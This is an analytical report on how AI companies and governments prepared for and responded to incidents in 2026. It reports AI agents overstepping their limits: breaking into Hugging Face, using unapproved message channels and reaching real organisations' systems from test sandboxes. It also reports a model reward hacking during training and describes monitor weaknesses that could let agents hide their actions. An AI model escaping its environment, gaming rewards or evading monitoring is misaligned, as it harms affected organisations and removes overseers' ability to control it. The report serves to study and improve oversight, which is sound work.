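Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make such frameworks compulsory, and companies' record on voluntary promises supports their case. Seventeen Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to test their models before release and throughout their use, but a Concordia AI survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. Three Chinese companies also signed international commitments in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but none has. Western companies have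 also been inconsistent, since eight of the twenty signatories failed to keep this promise.

A legal duty would ensure that the frameworks exist, but it would not make their thresholds precise. Chinese regulators may be more willing than Western ones to impose exact standards, since they set numerical pass marks for the tests in a 2025 standard on generative AI. Those tests cover 31 kinds of risk, mostly about content and service quality. Anyone who tried to set pass marks for tests on biological weapons or research automation would face the measurement problems that have troubled Anthropic and OpenAI.

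China has already responded quickly to a less serious danger. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails or business data. Regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The state controls these organisations directly, so the episode is limited evidence of how fast China could stop a dangerous program that private users had already downloaded.

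### What governments and companies have ready together

A government that learns of a dangerous model at night needs a direct line to someone at the company who can act, and the company needs a direct line to the government. The reporting laws provide only part of this, because they mainly require companies to send information to officials. In an emergency, officials may also need to warn a company about an attack or ask it to cut off a user.

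In the AI security agenda that Gekker and colleagues published in July 2026, experts ranked better sharing of incident reports and threat intelligence second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, have already agreed to share information about risks. Google DeepMind has also committed to share information with the authorities when a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels. Both arrangements are useful for early warning, but neither provides a staffed emergency line.

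Another idea is to place inspectors permanently inside AI companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. An inspector who already knew the staff and systems could find out what was happening much faster than an official who arrived after an incident. The nearest equivalent so far is a private arrangement, in which four organisations agreed in November to assess OpenAI from the inside. They work under contracts with the company and have no legal power to enter or to stop anything. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a voluntary accord with the White House, but thezvi points out that Sam Altman had pledged more in September.

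The agreements do give the public some information it would not otherwise have. Apollo will publish two reports, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something employees told Apollo's team, Apollo can disclose the refusal. A resident government inspector with a right to see records and a duty to alert officials at once could go further. Officials would still need the kind of power over releases and training that Amodei wants the government to have in order to stop the work.

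Gekker and colleagues conclude that governments, AI companies, other large businesses and civil society have yet to adopt systematic and sustainable practices for AI security. Among other remedies, they propose coordinated playbooks for responding to incidents and reporting them. A playbook could set out in advance how to rate an incident's severity, who contacts whom, which records everyone must keep, and what a developer must send a cloud company to get access to a model revoked. For example, Anthropic would have had less to arrange on the day it suspended Fable 5 if it had already tested a standard order for revoking access with Amazon.

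A company with a common playbook might follow the standard steps in an unusual emergency that calls for something else. Common playbooks are probably most useful for the parts that hardly vary, such as contact lists, evidence and the wording of orders, with the choice of safeguard left to people who understand the model.

The evidence for the proposal is a set of rankings by a fairly small group of experts, and some of the agenda's authors have a financial interest in its advice. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security assessments to AI companies. The disclosure statement lists the recommendations that most directly match Irregular's services, including specifications for top-tier red-teaming, which ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Response playbooks, which ranked third, are not on that list. The experts gave them this rank a year and a half after CISA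 published its own playbook, which suggests they did not think CISA's had met the need.

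## How responses went in the incidents of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents exceeded the limits their developers had set and gained access to systems they were not supposed to reach. Enough dates are public to work out how long some of the companies took to notice the activity, stop it, tell others and resume normal work.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. At the time, OpenAI was measuring their cyber skills with an evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August, describes three occasions when staff saw signs of trouble before the breach.

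On 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages through an unapproved channel and found forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. They took the service offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running in less than six hours.

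OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Within minutes of midnight on 8 July, Coordinated Universal Time, agents had reached the internet again.

On 5 July, responders quickly closed the routes they knew about, but OpenAI restarted the evaluations without establishing that the agents had stopped looking for others. The responders on call had come across the unapproved channel a week earlier. The leaders responsible for incident response, who could have demanded a longer stop, did not know about the channel or understand what the messages meant.

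Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. A fair judgement of the on-call staff would also have to consider how many similar alerts had come to nothing.

Even so, stopping the evaluation on 27 June would probably have cost little compared with what followed. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the breach had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Suppose stopping the evaluation would have cost $100,000 in lost work. At the lower estimate, stopping would have been worthwhile if it had more than a 2.5 percent chance of making the investigation unnecessary. The threshold would be lower still if the estimate included the delays to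 OpenAI's training and the harm to Hugging Face.

### From the breach to disclosure

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, announcing on 16 July that it had caught and contained an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent and had reported it to law enforcement. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

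On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, about activity inside OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. By then, the agents had gained much wider access to OpenAI's infrastructure.

On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored outside the company. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two while dealing with its own incident. Hugging Face had also found the address of one of OpenAI's internal services during its investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the probable connection that day and told the public on 21 July.

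OpenAI took nine days from the start of the breach to trace it to its own agents, and was partly lucky to do so. If the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone, there would have been no alert on 19 July, and OpenAI might have had to wait for Hugging Face to make the connection. Once OpenAI had the evidence, it informed others very quickly.

Shutting down the models took longer than stopping the evaluation:

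- On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off most of the research environment's connections to the internet.
- By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, and locked down the weights.
- On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of the models derived from it.
- On 29 July, it shut down one more version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic.

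The last version ran for six days after the reported shutdown. A company that keeps an up-to-date list of every running copy of a model, including experimental ones, could avoid this. The list would also need to record which models derive from which, because a faulty model's descendants may behave the same way.

### What OpenAI had ready

OpenAI had an automated security monitor, staff on call and records detailed enough to reconstruct most of what the agents had done. It also had good safeguards for the models it offers to customers but had left them out of the evaluation. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the standard instructions and software from its products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around it.

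OpenAI had to leave out the filters that block dangerous work to measure the models' full abilities, but it could have kept a monitor that checks what a model is doing and raises an alert only when the model leaves its assigned task. OpenAI already had such monitors, but it had concentrated them on the internal use of its frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not applied them to every run in which a model used tools, and had not switched them on for these tests.

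Most of the rest of the response was improvised. OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into the plan's categories of safety and security incidents. The company is now adding a procedure for models that act against their developers' intentions. It is meant to specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and allow a restart. For training runs, OpenAI plans three levels of response, from immediate containment to a correction before the next run.

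OpenAI is also working on a system that automatically ends an evaluation if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. This would not have changed the outcome on 27 June, when people answered and decided to let the evaluation continue. To handle a case like that, the company's new escalation rules need to be specific enough to make agents' use of an unapproved channel grounds for stopping, whether or not the person on call finds it alarming.

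### The first training pause

After the breach, OpenAI first paused the use of frontier models in its research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each type of work separately before allowing it to resume.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It gave no start or end date, but if the pause began when OpenAI contained the breach, it ended about two weeks before the announcement. Fortune reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, while the largest planned runs remained on hold.

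OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, 39 days after tracing the breach to its own agents, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. The breach was only one reason for the delay. On 7 August, OpenAI had also restricted its work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for such a reason. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

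OpenAI spent much of the time deciding what a safe research environment should look like and then building it. It defined its new security requirements in the weeks after the breach, and on 18 August it was still moving many kinds of work into environments that met them. If it had settled the requirements beforehand, it would only have had to build the environments and move the work. It sensibly moved safety and alignment research first, since the results could help it decide whether the remaining work was safe to resume.

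OpenAI announced some conditions for restarting the largest run. It wanted to use smaller runs to study the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models were aligned. It did not publish what results would be good enough. Outsiders know that the run restarted after the new requirements were in place, but they cannot tell how close the decision was.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

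OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July was also a warning sign for its competitors. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cyber evaluation records for cases where Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be closed. It found suspicious records the same day and stopped all its cyber evaluations.

By 24 July, Anthropic had identified three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The most serious one exposed a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic notified the three organisations and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July.

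The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic took 84 to 113 days to notice them. The first two organisations it reached had not noticed them either. Without the search, the incidents might have stayed unknown.

Anthropic had kept the records it needed to find the three incidents but had no reason to look for them earlier. Once it searched the records, it identified all three in about a day. The review covered 141,006 evaluation runs, and only six of them, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the incidents.

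Checking a sample is of little use when so few runs are relevant. Anthropic had generally run automated reviews after the event and on only a sample of its evaluation records, although it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time. It has not published the size of the sample. A random sample of 1 percent of runs would have about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of the six relevant runs, and a 10 percent sample would have only a 47 percent chance. An automated search of every run takes more computing power, but it can't miss a relevant run by leaving it out of the sample.

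Testing the connections before the evaluations could have prevented the incidents. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and neither realised that internet access was available. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have run such tests and monitored the evaluations as they ran. When two companies share a test, each can easily assume that the other has checked the isolation, so their agreement needs to specify who checks it and when.

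Anthropic decided to stop much faster than OpenAI had in June. It halted everything on the first day, before it knew how serious the incidents were. But it had just seen what happened at OpenAI, which made the decision far easier.

### Anthropic's partial restart

On 30 July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its instructions had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company also described two alignment problems. The models had reasoned in a biased way about whether the systems they reached were real, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. A company that acted only on the first explanation would have corrected the test environment without changing the models.

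Anthropic also paused its use of higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and built a classifier that recognises attempts to leave a test environment. When the classifier detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. For training, Anthropic adapted the classifier so that the models would not learn to evade it.

By 31 August, 39 days after the halt, the position was as follows:

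- Internal cyber evaluations were running again, with the riskiest ones in better isolated environments.
- External cyber evaluations had resumed under a new set of practices.
- Most reinforcement learning had resumed.
- Some high-risk training environments were waiting for a person to review them, and others for an improved version of the classifier.

Anthropic restarted most of this work before it finished investigating why the models behaved as they did. This is defensible if the new controls would contain the same behaviour, but it relies heavily on a classifier that was at most 39 days old. Keeping the least understood environments closed reduced the risk.

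The new practices for outside testers could have been ready before the incidents, since few of them require new technology. Testers should confirm before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, state clearly what the model may and may not do, and monitor each run as it happens. They should also check that every task has a solution. This last check may matter more than it appears, because agents that cannot complete a task in the intended way are more likely to look for another way. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93 percent of the tasks its agents discussed in their unapproved channel were among these 198.

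### Preparation that worked, and preparation that missed

A few months earlier, in April, Anthropic had prepared by redirecting roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moving some researchers to security and safeguards. Teams had to meet strict criteria before they could return to their previous work, and most had done so by early summer. The company concedes that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. While it improved the protection of its own systems, models with fewer safeguards were working in systems that belonged to others.

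A rollback in February went better. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking. The model was addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version saved before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training environments so that the model would not learn it again. The company could roll back because it was watching for such behaviour during training and had saved a suitable version. If it had noticed the problem only after training, it would have had to discard much more work or try to train the behaviour out.

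Monitoring did not always lead to a correction, even when the monitor worked and people looked at the alert. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of those it was using. It later discovered that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms. OpenAI's on-call staff had made a similar mistake in June.

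### Services Australia and Google

Much less is known about how two other incidents unfolded. On 18 June, an AI agent gained access to systems at Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's welfare payments. The Australian government was informed 84 days later, on 10 September. Google confirmed an incident from May only after a press inquiry in September, between 93 and 152 days later, depending on the exact dates.

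These dates do not show when each developer first knew of the incident. A developer that discovers an incident after 80 days and reports it within four needs better monitoring, while one that discovers it on the first day and then waits needs a rule about whom to tell and when. Outsiders cannot distinguish the two failures unless the company publishes the date of discovery, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for their July disclosures.

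Google confirmed its incident after a journalist asked about it. It may have informed anyone affected long before, and not every incident deserves a public announcement. But if companies confirm incidents only when somebody asks, the public record will mostly contain those that journalists happen to hear about. The legal reporting deadlines are much shorter than either delay, though they cover only certain serious incidents.

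Telling outsiders can also become a large task. OpenAI has reviewed its models' past activity since July and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If a team could confirm the facts and contact five organisations a week, it would need 20 weeks to reach 100. A company cannot prepare a complete list of contacts because it does not know in advance whom its agents will affect, but it can prepare a standard notice, a way to rank cases by urgency, and extra staff to send the notices. It can also arrange for national cybersecurity agencies to pass on warnings when an organisation does not answer, which happened at first with one of the three organisations in Anthropic's case.

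### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI stopped much of its research again in September, after a model in training gained limited access to the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the access to 2 September, but other reports give 20 September, which fits the timing of the pause better. OpenAI first stopped the affected run. By 25 September, it had announced a pause in all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and in any other use of them with tools. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. During the pause, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

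The pause ended on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, when OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models. It had barred internet access for frontier training, tightened its other controls and fixed previously unknown flaws that its AI agents had found while testing its restricted environments. OpenAI announced the restart 22 days later, on 23 October.

This restart came much sooner than the one in August. By September, OpenAI had built the monitors and isolated environments it was still designing in July, and it had the simple option of blocking the internet entirely. The incident was also far less serious, since the model obtained only limited access. Comparing the two pauses therefore does not reliably show how much time the earlier work saved.

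OpenAI's condition for resuming also depended on its own confidence, which outside findings give some reason to doubt. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

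### Where the time went

The table gives the dates of the five cases. Unless marked otherwise, each figure in brackets is the time since the date in the previous column.

| Incident | Event | Noticed | First contained | Disclosed | Work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July (8 days) | 20 July (1 day) | 21 July (1 day) | Largest training run, 28 August (38 days) |
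| Claude models at three organisations | April | 23 July (84 to 113 days) | 23 July (same day) | 30 July (7 days) | Partly, by 31 August (up to 32 days) |
| Services Australia | 18 June | Unclear | Unclear | To the government, 10 September (84 days after the event) | Unclear |
| Google | May | Unclear | Unclear | September (93 to 152 days after the event) | Unclear |
| OpenAI's model in training | 20 September | 20 September (15 minutes) | 20 September (about 2.5 hours) | By 25 September (up to 5 days) | 1 October (at least 6 days) |

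In the Hugging Face case, two weeks passed between the alert on 27 June and the breach, and this delay in deciding left Hugging Face exposed. A trigger would probably have prevented the attack if it had required staff to stop any evaluation in which agents used an unapproved channel, and to keep it stopped until someone had explained the agents' behaviour. After the breach, the longest delay was for repairs, which mainly held up OpenAI. Security requirements and isolated research environments prepared in advance would have shortened it.

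Most of Anthropic's delay came before it noticed the incidents. The easiest remedy would have been to test the connections before each evaluation. If the test had missed the open connection, an automated monthly search of all new records would have limited the delay to about 30 days, and a real-time monitor could have reduced it to minutes. These estimates assume that the search would have detected the incidents, which was easier in July, after OpenAI had described what to look for.

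In the Services Australia case, the 84 days were spent noticing the incident, reporting it, or both, and the remedy depends on how much time each took. Regular searches of past activity would shorten the time to notice. Shortening the time to report requires a deadline that starts when staff have good evidence of unauthorised access, even if they are still investigating the cause. In Google's case, the visible delay was in telling the public. If Google had had a rule on which incidents to publish and by when, the timing would not have depended on a journalist's question.

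In September, repairs again took longest at OpenAI. The company could have found some of the flaws sooner by having agents attack its research environments continuously, as it had already planned in August. The two and a half hours it took to stop the run matter more for safety, because a model can do a lot in that time. An automatic stop that worked as intended would have removed most of that delay.

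## Does preparing in advance work? The argument premise by premise

The incidents of 2026 show where particular responses lost time. They can't show by themselves that preparation is worthwhile, because the main reason for it is the possibility of much worse dangers than any company has yet faced. The general argument has four premises:

1. A recognisable warning comes before irreversible harm.
2. A company can specify the right response before it sees the danger.
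3. Preparation saves more than it costs.
4. The company acts when the trigger fires.

Someone who rejects one of these premises may still want safety measures, but usually different ones. For example, someone who expects no warning will want to restrict development now, and someone who doubts that companies will act will want the law to compel them.

### Whether a recognisable warning comes first

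Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if companies built it with today's methods. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book on the subject, they doubt that a clear warning will come first. They argue that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker system. They add that harm does not grow in proportion to ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

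They also expect people to misread the warnings that do come. Models have already tried to escape from the machines they run on, but only in contrived laboratory tests, in a small fraction of runs, and perhaps as role-play. If each attempt is only slightly more competent than the last, none will seem newsworthy. People might draw the wrong lesson even from a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might conclude that they had to build better defensive AI even faster.

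Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with COVID-19. Researchers still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but even a small chance that it did seems a good reason to ban the few experiments that make viruses more dangerous. As of August 2025, such research was still largely unrestricted worldwide.

This is good evidence that a shock doesn't produce a sensible response by itself, but weaker evidence against preparing for one. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves argue that warnings will be useful only if people prepare for them now. They object to waiting for a warning before taking the danger seriously, and they want to halt frontier development in the meantime.

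There are also reasons to expect partial failures before a complete one. Companies replace their models every few months, so a model with aims of its own might expect a successor with different aims and act before it was strong enough to succeed. Models' abilities are also uneven, so one that is excellent at hacking may be poor at judging its chances of success. But a model that believed it could pass its aims on to its successor would have a reason to wait.

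A warning can also be clear enough for the company that receives it but not for anyone else. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around its threshold for biological weapons when it announced its new policy in February. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

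Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards without being sure they were needed, but it found that such uncertainty made a weak case for asking governments and competitors to act. A plan that a company can carry out alone can therefore work with much weaker warning signs than a plan that needs other people to agree.

Past incidents can provide some evidence about whether warning signs come first. Investigators could look for earlier signs of each serious incident, mix those signs with ordinary alerts, and ask reviewers who don't know the outcomes to pick them out. The Hugging Face breach would count as a case with several signs, though they were easier to recognise afterwards. If reviewers recognised a sign for every one of 20 incidents, investigators could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 14 percent of incidents of that kind lack a recognisable sign.

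Such a result would be weak evidence about a model that hides its abilities, since that model would behave differently from the agents in the record. To test for this, researchers could train some models to conceal a skill and see whether testers can find them without knowing which they are. If testers repeatedly succeeded, a warning would be more likely, but the method might still not work on a model more capable than the testers.

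### Whether the response can be specified in advance

According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company cannot currently give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards it will then need. Anthropic had tried to do this for almost three years, and the policy's list of changes records several retreats.

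The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required stricter safeguards (ASL-3) for any model that reached a certain level of ability to copy itself and operate without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that this level did not justify ASL-3 safeguards and made it a checkpoint that triggers more tests and faster preparation. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often. In March 2025, it dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. It now considers fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and asks developers to make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

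Some of these changes probably reflect real learning. But a company that has become used to a worrying ability would also conclude that its old threshold was too strict, and outsiders can't easily tell which has happened. Anthropic also acknowledges that under the flexible standard, developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument.

The difficulty applies mainly to measures designed for one danger, such as a classifier for biological weapons. Monitoring, pauses and limits on access require much less detail about the danger. To stop the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff only had to know that the agents were not supposed to be exchanging messages, not why they were doing it.

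General measures still depend on assumptions, for example that the company controls every copy of the model or that the dangerous behaviour is visible. But a company can check these assumptions in advance without predicting the exact danger.

It is also much easier to specify when a pause should start than when it should end. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI development with NASA's response to the 1967 fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes and correct them, and six of the seven Apollo missions later sent to land on the moon succeeded. They argue that AI developers can't trace a model's unwanted behaviour to its causes in this way, and instead retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

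Some AI incidents have ordinary causes that engineers can find and fix, such as a test environment with an open connection to the internet. But when the cause lies in the model, a company may not know what it has to fix before it can resume. It can at least decide beforehand who must agree to a restart and what evidence they need, so that the pause doesn't end just because it has become expensive.

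A company that has a response ready may also use it for the wrong problem. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that some American officials wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then used the attacks as a reason to do it, although Iraq was largely unrelated to them. They cite this as a precedent for how a minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence if officials had prepared for a ban beforehand. A company could similarly respond to an unfamiliar failure with whichever safeguard it had already finished, even if that safeguard didn't address the failure.

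Researchers could test how much a company can specify in advance by giving experienced staff from elsewhere the plans that companies had before each incident of 2026. The staff would also get the information available at the time, and would say which measures they would order. If those measures would have contained most of the incidents, the lack of specific detail would matter less than Anthropic suggests. The researchers should score general and specialised measures separately, because general ones may do well even if specialised ones rarely fit.

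### Whether preparation saves more than it costs

Let w be the probability that a danger arises and gives a usable warning, s the probability that the prepared measure suits it, and a the probability that the company then uses the measure. Let B be the harm that the measure would avert beyond what an improvised response would, and C the cost of preparing it. Preparation is worthwhile when

w × s × a × B > C.

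If w is 0.5, s is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the measure has a 15 percent chance of working, so B must be more than about 6.7 times C. A company with 20 such measures could expect about three to work, and preparing the other 17 would not necessarily have been a mistake. But if the company almost never acts, so that a is only 0.05, the chance falls to 1.5 percent and B must be more than about 67 times C.

Anthropic's biology classifiers are some of the best evidence that the burden of preparing in advance can be acceptable. The company says its policy pushed it to develop them, and that it was able to introduce the ASL-3 safeguards with a reasonable burden on its operations.

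Safeguards may become much more expensive as they get stronger. The highest level in the research organisation RAND's security scale for model weights, Security Level 5, is meant to stop the most capable institutions even when they make stealing the weights a top priority. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that this is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Preparing could therefore be worthwhile against amateur weapon-makers but unrealistic for a single company against the most powerful states.

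Maintenance adds to the cost. A filter that costs 1 unit to build and 0.5 units a year to maintain will have cost 2.5 units after three years. A company that skips maintenance saves money, but s falls as the filter goes out of date.

A plan can also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. Suppose each new model carries a 1 percent risk of a catastrophe, and an emergency plan reduces this to 0.6 percent. If the company feels reassured enough to release two models instead of one, the total risk is about 1.2 percent, higher than the 1 percent without the plan. False assurance is especially likely when nobody has rehearsed the plan, because managers know it exists but not how well it works.

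A related objection is that once a company has the safeguards it promised in an if-then commitment, it can cite them as a reason to continue, even if they are weak. thezvi argues more broadly against Anthropic's "race to the top", the strategy of showing that responsible practices are possible so that competitors adopt them. He argues that Anthropic has to compete at the frontier to set this example, which encourages others to race towards superintelligence too. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate.

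Whether a plan does more good than harm depends on what the company would do without it. If the company would build the model anyway, the plan probably reduces the risk. If the company is undecided, it may go ahead because it has a plan.

Researchers could measure part of this effect by giving experienced reviewers identical test results for an invented model and telling half of them that the company has an emergency plan, without any evidence that the plan works. If those reviewers approved the release more often, they would be taking reassurance from an unproven plan. To measure the savings, companies would have to record the cost of every measure they prepare, including those they never use, and compare similar incidents with and without a prepared measure.

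### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the clearest case of a company reconsidering what it would do when a trigger fired. Williams and Freund assess the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

From September 2023, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If it could not introduce them in time, it would pause. In the first version of the promise, though, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it.

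Anthropic widened the exception in its second version, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger. Williams and Freund note that this clause was in a footnote and made all the commitments conditional in principle.

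Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic explained that the overall danger depends on what all developers do. It said that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

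This argument depends on how the other developers react. Suppose five developers each contribute one unit of risk. If one pauses and the rest carry on, the total falls from 5 to 4. The pause raises total risk only if it increases the risk from the other four by more than a quarter, perhaps because they gain customers and researchers or because important safety research stops. Anthropic's policy does not estimate this effect. A pause might also make the others more careful, and Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal of danger that could have prompted wider action.

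But Anthropic is right that the problem is real. If each of the five companies expects the others to continue, each can conclude that pausing alone would be useless or harmful, and all five units of risk remain. Pausing together would remove the whole risk, but no company can arrange that alone.

Anthropic's other reasons were that thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, that the political climate favoured competitiveness over safety regulation, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

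The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because reaching it could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. A severe planned response can therefore make a company less likely to declare that a threshold has been reached, at least when the company that would have to carry out the response also judges the evidence.

### What replaced the promise

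Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections. It now only recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger measures, such as RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to stop states from stealing model weights.

Anthropic also made some promises that depend on its competitors. The first two rows of the table below apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. The last row describes what remains when none of the specific promises applies.

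| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
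| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close, and at least one competitor has weak safeguards | No delay, though it would "strongly consider pausing" |

Competition is most dangerous in the last situation, the only one for which Anthropic makes no firm promise. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have clear evidence of a lead. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The February version did not mention pausing outside the listed situations. Anthropic added that possibility 37 days later and described the April changes as mostly clarifications.

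Anthropic has replaced some of its old requirements with public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals are not binding, but the company reports whether it meets them. One goal, due by 1 January 2027, was to match its bounty participants at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biology classifiers from April to September.

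This result suggests that a non-binding goal can motivate a company when it is achievable. But Anthropic judged its own success, and better red-teaming doesn't require it to give up a product or fall behind a competitor. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the company would accept a long pause.

### The charge of a broken promise

Some critics accuse Anthropic of making its commitment appear more binding than it was. Williams and Freund think that many people understood the promise to pause as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. They understand why some people trust the company's new commitments less.

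The exception in the old policy is a partial defence, since anyone who read the footnote could see that the promise had limits. But Anthropic did not invoke the exception. It removed the promise instead, and said that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen.

The rewrite therefore shows that a company can change the rule before the trigger fires, which is a different weakness from ignoring a trigger that has fired. If a company can rewrite a promise at any time, the promise constrains it only to the extent that a rewrite would cause embarrassment, lost trust and internal opposition.

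Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more positively. They think Anthropic had two other options. It could have kept the promise and fallen behind if it had to pause, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the danger its models added. They prefer that Anthropic dropped the promise openly and added other measures. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought less was lost than other critics did.

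They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic admitted the danger in a Risk Report but justified the release, it would probably face much less outcry than if it broke a promise to pause. Other companies might also weaken their own commitments without publishing as much in return. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unconditional commitments.

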